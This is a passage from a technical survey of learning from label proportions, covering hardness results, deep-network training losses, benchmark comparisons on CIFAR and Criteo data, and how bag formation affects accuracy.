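| Size at most k | LTF | open for k ≥ 4 as of 2022 | 1/k | Saket, 2022 |
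| Size at most 2 | OR | no fixed fraction, unless P = NP | any fixed fraction | Guruswami and Saket |
| Size at most k | Parity | 1/2^(k−2) | k/2^(k−1) | Guruswami and Saket |

For parities with k = 2, both fractions equal 1, so there is no hardness. With k = 10, they are about 0.4% and 2%.

Some rules are hard to fit even to a single bag. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (Fish and Reyzin, 2020) studies a learner that receives one bag and only has to match the share of positives in the population. The paper proves that this is NP-hard for ORs. The learner has to find a list of words such that exactly the right number of emails contain at least one of them, and the sets of emails containing each word can overlap in complicated ways. For LTFs over uniformly distributed yes-or-no features, the learner can simply pick a random direction and move the cutoff until the right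 number of instances lies above it. This matches the total without learning anything about which instances are positive.

### Recovering the direction from Gaussian data

The hard cases consist of carefully constructed bags. Brahmbhatt, Saket and Raghuveer (2023), in *PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions*, show that the problem becomes tractable when the features follow a Gaussian distribution, an LTF determines the labels, and every bag of size k has the same proportion α, with members that are independent given their labels. Their method compares two covariance matrices:

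- Σ_B is the covariance of one random member of a random bag.
- Σ_D is the covariance of the difference between two distinct members of the same bag.

If the two members were unrelated, Σ_D would be 2Σ_B. But the bag has a fixed number of positives, so once we pick a positive, the remaining members contain slightly fewer positives. Two distinct members therefore have different labels more often than two independent draws would. This adds a term to the covariance:

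Σ_D = 2Σ_B + [2α(1 − α)/(k − 1)] δδᵀ,

where δ is the average positive minus the average negative. For any direction r, the ratio of the two variances is

rᵀΣ_D r / rᵀΣ_B r = 2 + [2α(1 − α)/(k − 1)] (r·δ)² / rᵀΣ_B r.

The ratio is largest when r is proportional to Σ_B⁻¹δ. For Gaussian features, this is the direction w of the true classifier, up to sign.

For example, let the features be independent standard Gaussians, and let each bag contain one instance from each side of a boundary through the origin. The difference between the two members has a variance of 3.27 across the boundary and 2 in every direction along it. In bags of 50 with 25 positives, the variance across the boundary is only 2.03, so the learner needs many more bags to distinguish it from 2.

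The learner estimates both matrices from a sample of bags and finds the best direction w by computing an eigenvector. The ratio is the same for w and −w, so the learner keeps whichever satisfies more bags. If every bag is exactly half positive, both satisfy the same bags and the learner can't tell which is correct. To set the cutoff when bags contain j positives, the learner takes the j-th highest score in each bag as a candidate and keeps the candidate that satisfies the most bags. The number of bags required is polynomial in the number of features, the bag size and the inverse of the error.

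Unlike the mean map, this method works when every bag has the same proportion. It requires the members of a bag to be independent given their labels, because a shared regional or patient effect would also change Σ_D. The formula for Σ_D holds for other distributions, but then Σ_B⁻¹δ is not always the direction of the best classifier.

Brahmbhatt and colleagues tested the method on 25 artificial datasets per setting, each with 2,000 training bags from a Gaussian distribution centered at zero. They compared it with the best of 100 random LTFs and, for bags of three, with Saket's 2022 algorithm. The table gives the percentage of test instances classified correctly.

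| Features | Bag | Covariance method | Best random LTF | Saket's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 with 1 positive | 98.3 | 77.2 | 67.3 |
| 50 | 3 with 1 positive | 95.2 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 50 with 35 positives | 97.9 | 77.2 | not applicable |
| 50 | 50 with 35 positives | 94.7 | 61.0 | not applicable |

The comparison with Saket's algorithm is uneven, because it was so slow that it received only 200 bags.

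### Worst cases and ordinary data

NP-hardness is a worst-case result and does not imply that typical collections of bags are hard. In simulations, Saket's algorithms often did much better than their guarantees. In Saket's 2021 simulations on 200 random pairs of instances, the algorithm satisfied 182 pairs on average when instances had ten features, against a guarantee of about 74. With 100 features, it satisfied 97, about as many as the best of 100 random LTFs.

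For bags of three, Saket also measured accuracy on individual instances. With ten features and 100 bags in which the instances lay close to the boundary, the algorithm satisfied 97% of the bags and correctly classified 98.6% of test instances. With 40 features and instances farther from the boundary, it satisfied 40% of the bags and correctly classified 53% of instances, little better than random LTFs. These bags were random, so the theorem does not explain the failure. One hundred bags may have been too few for 40 features.

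For small bags, the theorems also limit the accuracy an algorithm can guarantee on individuals. In bags of two, each wrong label makes at most one bag's total wrong, so a classifier that labels 73% of the instances correctly satisfies at least 46% of the bags, which is more than 4/9. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee 73% accuracy for every such collection. For bags of 100, the same argument only rules out a guarantee of more than about 99%, because a few errors per bag can make nearly every total wrong.

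Computational hardness is separate from how much data the learner needs. For example, Li and colleagues' guarantee for strict matching assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest mismatched bags, but gives no fast way to find it. The hardness theorems for LTFs also apply to learners that combine a fixed number of LTFs, but not to neural networks whose size grows with the problem.

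## Training deep networks on bag proportions

Most deep-learning methods for LLP build on a multi-class proportion-matching loss that Ardehaly and Culotta proposed in 2017. Ma, Chen and colleagues write this loss as the cross-entropy between a bag's reported class shares and the network's average prediction for the bag (*Forming Auxiliary High-confident Instance-level Loss to Promote Learning from Label Proportions*, 2024).

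### One training step

The last layer of the network is a softmax, which turns raw scores into class probabilities that add up to 1. Training repeats five steps:

1. Load several whole bags. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ma and colleagues loaded 1,024 images at a time in their moment-matching experiments, which is 64 bags of 16 or 8 bags of 128.
2. Run the network on every image to get the probability h_c(x) of each class c.
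3. Average these probabilities over each bag to get h̄_c.
4. Compute the loss −Σ α_c log h̄_c, where α_c is the reported share of class c.
5. Backpropagate, which means working out how each weight affects the loss and adjusting the weights to reduce it.

In the earlier folder, 75% of the emails are spam and the predicted spam probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.65, so the loss pushes all four predictions up, including the one for the legitimate email. The push on an email's raw score is proportional to h(1 − h), so it is strongest for the email at 0.6 and weakest for the one at 0.9. The push stops once the average reaches 0.75. The network learns to tell the emails apart only because similar emails in other folders receive different pushes.

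Training on large bags takes a lot of memory because the gradient for each member depends on the average prediction over the whole bag. The network must therefore process every member before backpropagating, and the simplest implementation stores the intermediate results for all of them. Running the network once to compute the average, then again on small chunks with separate backpropagation through each, reduces memory use but takes more computation.

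Large bags also make it easy to reach a low loss with useless predictions. Giving every item the same prediction, such as the earlier 0.75 for every email in a folder, fits a single bag perfectly and is still nearly optimal across many random bags. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every image a probability of 10% for each class has a loss about 0.3 higher than a perfect classifier when bags contain 16 images, and only about 0.04 higher when they contain 128. With individual labels the difference is 2.3. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make only 390 bags of 128, so the network has little to learn from.

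### Consistency, pseudo-labels and confidence

A common addition to the training loss penalizes the network if its prediction changes when the input changes slightly, such as when an image is shifted. *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* takes this approach. The penalty does not rule out a network that gives the same prediction for every input, because that network's predictions never change.

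Other methods give each image a pseudo-label and train on it. *Optimal transport* assigns each class as many images as the bag has members of that class. Among the assignments that meet this constraint, it chooses the one that minimizes the sum of −log predicted probability over the images. A 2019 method called ROT finds an approximate solution by repeatedly rescaling the predictions, first so that each image's probabilities add up to 1 and then so that each class's total equals its reported count. This produces soft labels, such as 80% cat and 20% dog.

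Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, solve the assignment problem exactly and get one definite label per image. Suppose a bag contains one cat, one dog and one bird, and the network predicts these probabilities:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Labeling each image with its own most likely class gives two cats and a dog. Of the six assignments that fit the proportions, the most probable labels A as a cat, B as a dog and C as a bird, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. With two classes, finding this assignment is the sorting step of the alternating mean map.

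Two of these three pseudo-labels are doubtful, since the network gives each a probability of only 0.3. The method keeps a pseudo-label only if its probability is at least 0.6, so it would train on A alone. It takes the pseudo-label from a mildly altered copy of the image, such as a flipped one, and trains the network to predict that label from a heavily altered copy. Training also uses the loss for whole bags throughout.

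The 2024 paper weights pseudo-labels instead of applying a cutoff. Each image's pseudo-label is its most likely class, and the weight is the product of two factors. The first is smaller when the network spreads the image's probability over many classes. The second shrinks as the spread of that class's probability across the bag moves away from what the class's known proportion implies. For example, if a bag of 16 contains two cats, the cat probability should be concentrated on two images.

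The dual-constraint paper compares these methods on random bags. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly with bags of 128. CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet have 100 classes each.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 65.0 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Consistency penalty | 63.9 | 37.4 | 9.7 |
| Optimal transport, soft labels (ROT) | 92.2 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
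| Entropy weights | 93.6 | 72.2 | 16.9 |
| Exact assignment with a cutoff | 94.5 | 73.3 | 19.0 |
| Training with every label | 96.1 | 79.9 | 74.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the best method came within two points of full supervision. But pseudo-labels can also reduce accuracy, because a network that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them. ROT did worse than plain matching on both datasets with 100 classes. On miniImageNet, no method got close to full supervision.

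Some of the gain comes from the heavily altered copies, which probably helped every method in the table except plain matching and full supervision. ROT reached 92.2% here but only 35.0% in the moment-matching paper, which used standard alterations. Plain matching, however, scored similarly in both (65.0% and 60.0%). The additions also slow training. On CIFAR-100, a pass through the data took 51 seconds with exact assignment and 18 seconds with plain matching.

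*Robust Label Proportions Learning* first trains the network without labels by contrasting images with one another, and later splits its pseudo-labels into high-confidence and low-confidence sets.

### The likelihood of the reported counts

Plain matching compares averages, but the network's predictions also imply a probability for every possible set of class counts in a bag. If the labels are independent given the features, the counts follow a *Poisson multinomial distribution*, like the totals from rolling one die per image, each with its own probabilities. A learner can then choose the network that makes the reported counts most probable.

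This removes the tie between flat and perfect predictions, which both have the right average. If all four emails in the folder have a predicted spam probability of 0.75, the probability of exactly three spam emails is 4 × 0.75³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.42. If the predictions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, that probability is 1.

The difficulty is the computing time. For a bag of k images and q classes, the best exact method takes time proportional to k^(q−1) log k, according to Ma and colleagues. With 64 images and ten classes, k^(q−1) is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

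Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification*, reduce the cost by treating one class at a time against all the rest. For each class, a bag of k images can contain 0, 1, …, k members, so the count is one of k + 1 values, and the network learns to predict which. Suppose it gives two images probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of being a cat. Multiplying one factor per image gives

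(0.3 + 0.7z)(0.8 + 0.2z) = 0.24 + 0.62z + 0.14z².

The coefficients are the probabilities of zero, one and two cats. If the bag has one cat, the loss is −log 0.62. The computation takes time proportional to k log k with a fast Fourier transform. On CIFAR-10 with bags of 32, each training pass took about three seconds, the same as with plain matching.

The count distribution determines the set of predicted probabilities in the bag, but not which image each probability belongs to. Swapping the probabilities of two images, say 0.7 and 0.2, leaves the distribution unchanged, so the network still has to learn from other bags which images look like cats. Treating classes separately also ignores that an image labeled cat cannot also be labeled dog.

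In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10 with random bags of 128, this method reached 76.0% and plain matching 49.2%. The moment-matching paper found a much smaller gap, 64.4% against 60.0%. On CIFAR-100, the same paper found that the method did worse than plain matching, averaging 46.8% against 52.4% over four bag sizes. One likely reason is that with 100 classes, each one-against-the-rest problem has very few positives.

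*Particle Flow for Learning from Label Proportions* also improves on plain matching, but without modeling the counts. It creates artificial points with known labels, called anchors, and moves them until their distribution resembles that of the bag members. The classifier then trains on both the anchors and the bag proportions. According to the paper's analysis, the method depends on bags having sufficiently different proportions.

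### Matching pairs of labels

*Moment matching* keeps the link between classes but avoids the full likelihood. Plain matching asks how often a random member of the bag belongs to class c. Moment matching also asks how often two different members, drawn in order, belong to classes c and d. The proportions alone determine the answer:

M_cd = kα_c (kα_d − 1[c = d]) / (k(k − 1)),

where 1[c = d] is 1 if the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise. The subtraction is there because the learner cannot draw the same member twice. The network's version of this quantity is

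M_cd(h) = Σ_{i≠j} h_c(x_i) h_d(x_j) / (k(k − 1)),

and training brings the two closer together with a cross-entropy loss.

The folder with three spam emails and one legitimate one has 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of emails. Both emails are spam in 3 × 2 = 6 of them, only the first is spam in 3, only the second is spam in 3, and there are no pairs in which neither is spam. The table compares these shares with three sets of predictions, all of which have the correct average, 0.75.

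| Spam probabilities | Both spam | One of each | Both legitimate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 1.125 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.088 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.040 |

Plain matching gives the three sets of predictions the same loss, while the loss on pairs is lower for predictions that distinguish between the emails. This difference shrinks as bags grow. For a flat prediction, the error in the share of spam pairs is α(1 − α)/(k − 1), which is 0.0625 for four emails but 0.0015 for 128.

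The method extends to triples and larger groups. Because order does not matter, eight labels drawn from ten classes can form 24,310 combinations, rather than the 100 million possible if order counted. Ma and colleagues used groups of up to eight on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, they stopped at three, because groups of four already have about 4.4 million combinations.

### Results on images and blood cells

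The moment-matching paper trained a standard image network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data. It used both random bags and bags of similar images formed by clustering. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Method | Random bags of 16 | Random bags of 128 | Similar images, bags of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 94.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |
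| Proportional value classification | 92.0 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Debiased square loss | 93.5 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Plain matching | 93.5 | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| Label-noise correction | 75.3 | 60.0 | 72.7 |
| Particle flow | 92.7 | 40.1 | 69.6 |
| Centered loss | 45.4 | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| EasyLLP | 33.0 | 26.4 | 10.8 |

*Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* treats the bag's proportions as a source of noisy individual labels and adjusts the loss for the noise.

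These figures are too optimistic for all methods because the paper reports each run's highest test accuracy at any point during training, averaged over three runs. Someone training a model without labels would not know when to stop, so they could not count on reaching these accuracies.

Moment matching was barely better than plain matching with bags of 16. Its largest gain on random bags of CIFAR-10 images came with bags of 64, where it reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for plain matching. It had the best average accuracy for each dataset and type of bag, but it was not always best for the largest bags. On CIFAR-100 with random bags of 128, for example, it reached 23.8%, while the debiased square loss reached 25.7%.

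Bags in the blood-cell test came from real patients. Most of the 245 training bags held the cells of one patient each, with between 1 and 207 cells per bag, and the test patients were different people. The labels covered 13 cell types, some of them rare, so accuracy can be misleading. *Macro-F1* gives rare types equal weight by averaging the F1 scores of all classes. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members the model finds with the share of its predictions for the class that are right. If one type made up 66% of the cells, a model that always predicted it would have an accuracy of 66% but a macro-F1 of about 6%.

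| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching, groups of up to 8 | 93.9 | 69.8 |
| Moment matching, groups of up to 3 | 91.9 | 51.8 |
| Proportional value classification | 92.8 | 58.4 |
| Debiased square loss | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| Optimal transport, soft labels (ROT) | 94.1 | 56.1 |
| Plain matching | 77.4 | 29.1 |
| Centered loss | 66.3 | 12.5 |
| EasyLLP | 38.0 | 11.5 |

ROT has the highest accuracy, but moment matching is almost 14 points ahead on macro-F1, so it is better on the rare types. This lead comes from the larger groups. With groups of up to three, moment matching falls behind ROT. The paper again picked the best point in each run, this time by macro-F1 on the test cells.

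### Why the corrected losses collapse

EasyLLP and the centered loss are unbiased on random bags, yet they come last in both tables, partly because their losses can be negative. In random bags of 16 with ten equally common classes, EasyLLP gives each member a corrected label of −1.5 for a class absent from the bag and −0.5 for a class that occurs once. These two cases make up about half of all corrected labels, so the network can often lower its log loss without limit, as in the earlier example with folders of 100 emails.

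This is consistent with the theory. The loss is correct on average over new bags for any fixed network, but training reuses the same bags hundreds of times. A large network can memorize which images are in bags with few cats and push their predicted cat probability to zero, so the training loss keeps falling while the predictions get worse. The centered loss has the same weakness. Even without memorization, neither correction is valid for bags of similar images.

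Simple repairs help somewhat. Taking the absolute value of the loss raised EasyLLP from 33.0% to 57.3% on random bags of 16, though it makes the loss biased. In the proportional-value paper's tests with random bags of 128, *flooding*, which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level, raised EasyLLP from 37.4% to 47.5%, close to the 49.2% from plain matching.

The papers that introduced the corrected losses report better results. The centered loss did well on large bags in Applebaum and colleagues' experiments, which they call "somewhat preliminary". They measured the log loss on test data instead of accuracy, because advertisers need good probabilities to set their bids. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that their centered square loss reached higher accuracy with fewer samples than recent baselines. That loss is a sum of squares, so it can never be negative, and it is designed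 for two classes. The bad results above are a reason to avoid combining the log loss with ten or more classes and long training, but they are weak evidence about the square loss with two classes.

### Choosing a model without labels

With LLP, a learner has no labeled instances to help it choose a method, its settings and when to stop training. It can still hold out whole bags and compare the network's predictions with their reported proportions. This comparison quickly reveals a network that predicts a single class, because its totals are far off. It is much worse at revealing a flat network, whose totals are nearly right when random bags are large. Plotting the average entropy of the predictions during training, as the proportional-value paper does, can help because a flat network's entropy stays high. But high entropy is also correct if the features do not determine the labels.

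For random bags, the corrected losses are useful for comparing models on held-out bags, even if they are poor for training. The network cannot have fit the noise in bags it has not seen, and a negative value for some bags does no harm. Applebaum and colleagues choose between models with a tournament. For each pair of models, they compute the difference in centered loss on every bag, split the bags into groups, average the differences within each group and take the median of these averages. The median keeps a few extreme bags from determining the result, which matters for the log loss because it has no upper limit.

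Their variance bound gives an idea of how many bags this takes. Suppose two binary classifiers disagree on 10% of instances. With 400 held-out random bags, the average estimated difference between their error rates has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whatever the bag size. With 400 labeled instances, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points. The true difference cannot exceed 10 points, so 400 bags are enough to identify a clearly worse model but not to choose between two similar ones.

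For patients, regions and other structured bags, the centered loss is no longer reliable. If the label rule is stable, the learner can compare models by the probability they assign to each class's reported count in held-out bags. In the folder with three spam emails, the sharp predictions score higher than the flat ones. This score assumes that labels are independent given the features, which may not hold for cells from one patient. The learner should also keep all bags from the same patient or region on the same side of the split, or a model that has memorized the patient will look better than it is.

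## How bag size and bag formation affect accuracy

When bags contain k instances drawn at random and a share p of the population is positive, the reported proportions have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). With p = 0.25, this is 0.054 for bags of 64 and 0.019 for bags of 512. A model that gives every instance a probability of 25% therefore fits the proportions better as bags grow, like the flat image predictions described earlier. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the number of instances a learner needs can grow in proportion to k, because a large bag is only about as informative as a small one.

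### Grouping by a shared feature

Now suppose that each bag holds emails from one sender's domain, and that half of the domains send 10% spam and the other half 40%. If p_g is the spam rate of domain g, the variance of the proportions is

Var(p_g) + E[p_g(1 − p_g)]/k.

The first term does not shrink as bags grow. The standard deviation is 0.16 for bags of 64 and still 0.15 for bags of 512, so a model that predicts 25% for every email fits badly at any size. With the square loss, k times the expected matching loss is

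R(h) + (k − 1) E[(h_g − p_g)²],

where R(h) is the instance-level risk and h_g is the model's average prediction in domain g. With random bags, the penalty applies only to the overall rate. Here it applies to the rate of every domain.

The drawback is that emails from one domain resemble each other, so the learner has to work out the differences within a domain from chance differences between that domain's bags. If half of all emails contain a link, the share with a link varies by 6.3 points between random bags of 64. Between bags from a domain where 90% of emails contain a link, it varies by only 3.8 points, which makes it harder to learn whether links indicate spam in that domain. If the whole domain forms a single bag, the learner has no other bags from that domain to compare it with. And if the model is too simple to fit everything, the factor k − 1 favors fitting the domain rates over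 distinguishing between emails.

### LLP-Bench

Brahmbhatt and colleagues built LLP-Bench to study these effects on a large scale. It contains 70 datasets from two logs published by the advertising company Criteo. One log records whether users clicked on each of about 45 million ads, and the other records a numerical outcome for each of 1.7 million clicks. Eight of the datasets use random bags of 64 to 512 instances, and 62 use feature bags.

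To make the feature bags, Brahmbhatt and colleagues grouped instances by each categorical column and by each pair of columns. They dropped bags with fewer than 50 or more than 2,500 members, and then dropped any grouping that kept less than 30% of the instances. No single column met the 30% threshold, and the best one in the click log kept only 22% because its other values were too rare or too common. Of the 351 possible groupings of the click log, 52 remained.

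Four measures describe how hard a dataset is:

- the standard deviation of the label proportions
- the average squared distance between instances in different bags, divided by the average within bags
- the mean bag size
- the distribution of bag sizes

Brahmbhatt and colleagues trained the same small neural network with nine methods on the click data. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for five of them. The network reached an AUC of about 80% when trained with individual labels.

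| Method | Random bags of 64 | Random bags of 512 | Range over 52 feature-bag datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching, log loss | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.9–77.0 |
| Matching with a similarity penalty | 77.4 | 73.1 | 72.8–77.6 |
| EasyLLP | 75.7 | 70.1 | 64.6–71.6 |
| Optimal transport, soft labels | 74.4 | 65.2 | 67.8–72.5 |
| Mean map | 63.2 | 62.3 | 60.4–67.4 |

Plain matching lost only 2.3 points as random bags became eight times larger, partly because the log is so large that its training portion still fills about 70,000 bags of 512. Pseudo-labels from optimal transport lost the most, at 9 points. The similarity penalty, which discourages different predictions for similar instances, gave the best result on 41 of the 52 feature-bag datasets but worsened results on large random bags.

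EasyLLP assumes random bags, so its low scores on feature bags are expected. The mean map did poorly on both kinds. Random bags satisfy its assumption about class averages, so violations of that assumption alone cannot explain the result. Random bags of 64 have nearly equal label proportions, which amplifies the noise in the estimated class averages. The mean map also minimized a different objective from the other four methods.

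On the feature bags, AUC rose clearly with the spread of the label proportions, rose moderately with the separation between bags, and fell moderately with mean bag size. Brahmbhatt and colleagues describe these trends without giving correlation coefficients. Every method did best on the column pair (C3, C11), which has mostly small, well-separated bags with widely varying label proportions. Every method did worst on (C6, C10), which has larger bags with similar features and label proportions.

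The trends are hard to separate because larger bags also tend to have more similar proportions. The feature-bag and random-bag columns in the table are not directly comparable, because each feature-bag dataset includes only the 14 to 25 million instances that passed the filters, in both training and testing. All the scores are slightly inflated, since Brahmbhatt and colleagues report the best test result during each training run.

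For the numerical outcome, the best method depended on how the bags were formed. As the size of random bags grew from 64 to 512, the mean squared error of plain matching rose from 159 to 229, compared with 147 for training on individual labels. The error of a method that trains on randomly weighted combinations of bags rose only from 162 to 185. On feature bags, this method was no better than plain matching and sometimes worse.

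### Random and feature bags of equal size

Another experiment in LLP-Bench removes the differences in size and population. Brahmbhatt and colleagues sorted the whole training set by a pair of columns, shuffled the rows within each group, and cut the list into bags of equal size. The table gives the AUC of plain matching for random bags and for bags made from three of the pairs.

| Bags | Association with the label | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
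|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.2 |
| Grouped by C1 and C10 | 0.22 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| Grouped by C2 and C7 | 0.32 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Grouped by C4 and C7 | 0.39 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

The association is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, it equals the standard deviation of the groups' positive rates divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall positive rate. If a quarter of the instances are positive, a V of 0.22 means that the standard deviation of the groups' rates is about 10 percentage points, and a V of 0.39 means it is about 17.

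Grouping made almost no difference for bags of 64. For bags of 512, the gain over random bags grew from zero to 1.3 points as the association strengthened. Scores varied by less than 0.1 points between data splits, so the gain is real, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap to training with individual labels. EasyLLP did worse with grouped bags at every size. On bags of 64 grouped by C1 and C10, its AUC was 60.4, compared with 75.7 on random bags.

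Clustering helped much more in Ma and colleagues' moment-matching experiments on images. On CIFAR-100 with bags of 128, plain matching classified 17.7% of test images correctly with random bags and 46.1% with bags of similar images. With bags of 16, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 71.1% and 71.4%. Similar images often share a class, so class proportions probably varied much more across the clustered bags.

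How bags are formed can also change which method is best. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four bag sizes. The last column is for bags built by fixing the label proportions first and then choosing examples to match.

| Method | Random | Similar images | Proportions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 79.7 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Proportional value classification | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.3 |

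Franco argued in the announcement of *Dependence and Model Selection in LLP* (2023), a paper with Crovella and Comarela, that no single algorithm is best because the choice of method depends on the variant of the problem. Random bags are the "naive" variant of the four introduced earlier, and bags grouped by features the model can see are usually "intermediate".

### Choosing the bags

An aggregator can sometimes choose which instances to group together, as long as each bag meets a minimum size. The best grouping depends on the model and the loss.

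Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning from Aggregated Data* that grouping by features can lose nothing for an *additive model*, whose score is a sum of parts that each use only some of the features. Suppose a click model adds a score for a person's age group to a score for their region. Under the log loss, the gradient for the age score of people in their thirties is the sum of their predicted click probabilities minus their number of clicks. The only label information the learner needs for this gradient is the group's total clicks, and the result is the same as with individual labels. Training the region scores requires a second set of totals, by region.

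Chen and colleagues trained a model on 41 million Criteo records, using label totals for pairs of columns and a small neural network for each pair. The model performed identically whether trained on totals or individual labels. Random bags gave higher errors, which grew with bag size, but each record contributed to several totals in the grouped version and only one in the random version. The result covers only additive models, and some groups may be smaller than a privacy rule allows.

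*PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) considers a learner that trains on each instance separately, using its bag's proportion as the label. Bags should then contain instances with similar label probabilities. For example, eight emails might have spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Sorting them and cutting the list in half gives two bags with expected proportions of 0.8 and 0.2, so every email's expected training label is within 0.1 of its true probability. If both bags had an expected proportion of 0.5, the gap would be as large as 0.4. For linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues prove that some sorted arrangement always minimizes the part of their error bound that depends on differences within bags.

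The learner does not know these probabilities in advance, so PriorBoost works in rounds. It first trains a model on random bags from one slice of the data. In each later round, it uses the latest model to sort a new slice into bags, requests their totals and trains a new model on that slice alone. In a simulated linear regression with about a million instances, 256 rounds and bags of up to 64, the final error at every bag size matched the error from training with individual responses. Keeping the early slices in the training set made the results worse, because their bags were poorly sorted.

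With random bags, this way of training causes the shrinkage described earlier, which Javanmard and colleagues analyzed and which matching avoids. The experiment therefore does not show that sorted bags would still be more accurate than random bags under a better loss. Sorted bags may also protect privacy less than their size suggests, because a bag that is entirely positive reveals every member's label.

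Matching needs a different arrangement of bags. Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, bound the error of linear regression with the matching loss. The bound is smallest when the bags' average features vary about equally in every direction, a condition that does not depend on the labels. They compared three ways of forming bags on 50,000 simulated instances with 32 features. The table gives the squared distance between the learned and true coefficients.

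| Bags | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of similar features | 0.0082 | 0.0392 |
| Random | 0.0099 | 0.0423 |
| Clusters of similar labels | 0.0458 | 0.0629 |

Grouping by label, which suits the loss in PriorBoost, was clearly the worst choice for matching. Feature clusters beat random bags by less than the variation between runs. With 32 unrelated features, the instances within even the best clusters of ten are not very similar to each other.

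### Designing bags under a minimum size

An example shows how much accuracy a designer can gain. A dataset has 100,000 people, a quarter of them positive, and each bag must contain at least 100 people. Two yes-or-no features, A and B, are unrelated. Each applies to half of the people and has a small effect on the probability of a positive label. The learner fits a linear model by matching with the square loss. The table gives the standard error of each estimated effect, in percentage points.

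| Design | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 random bags | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 bags, each with one value of A | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 2 bags, one for each value of A | 0.27 | cannot be estimated |
| 1,000 bags, each half with A and half without | cannot be estimated | 2.7 |
| 1,000 bags, each with one value of A and one of B | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Grouping examples into bags by a feature makes that feature's effect as easy to estimate as it would be with individual labels. This does not make the other feature's effect harder to estimate, as long as the designer splits large groups into bags of the minimum size. Balancing the bags removes the variation between them that the learner needs.

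The designer should therefore group by the features that probably matter most for the label, using data from earlier rounds to find them. Grouping by every feature is rarely possible, since 20 yes-or-no features define about a million combinations. If the rules allow each person to contribute to several totals, the designer can publish one set of totals for each important feature or pair of features, as Chen and colleagues do.

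The model's inputs should also include the features that define the bags. If the designer forms bags using only those features, knowing an instance's bag adds no information about its label beyond the features, so the stable label rule holds automatically. Plain matching is then a better choice than EasyLLP or the centered loss, which need random bags. A few hundred random bags are still worth setting aside for comparing the finished models with the centered loss.

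If the aggregator also adds random noise to each total, bags larger than the minimum size can work better, because the same amount of noise changes the proportion of a large bag less than that of a small one. In PriorBoost's experiments, when the noise provided a fixed level of protection, the best bag size increased with the amount of data.

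## Two bags: unlabeled sets, positive-unlabeled learning and class-prior estimation

Two large bags are enough to train a classifier if their proportions differ and each class has the same feature distribution in both. The mixture equations above recover the class distributions from two such bags. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses the same algebra to build a training loss for any model, including deep networks.

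In this section, θ and θ′ are the shares of positives in two unlabeled sets U and U′, with θ > θ′, and p is the share in the population where the classifier will work. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on an instance if it is positive and ℓ₋ the loss if it is negative. The instance-level risk is

R = p E_P[ℓ₊] + (1 − p) E_N[ℓ₋],

where E_P and E_N are averages over positives and negatives. The learner can't compute either average directly, but the mixture equations give

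E_P[ℓ₊] = ((1 − θ′) E_U[ℓ₊] − (1 − θ) E_U′[ℓ₊]) / (θ − θ′),

E_N[ℓ₋] = (θ E_U′[ℓ₋] − θ′ E_U[ℓ₋]) / (θ − θ′).

Substituting these into R leaves only averages over unlabeled data. For the folders with 75% and 25% spam and p = 0.3, each email in the first folder contributes 0.45ℓ₊ − 0.35ℓ₋, and each in the second contributes 1.05ℓ₋ − 0.15ℓ₊. On average, the negative weights cancel the loss from non-spam in the first folder and spam in the second.

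### Why one set is not enough

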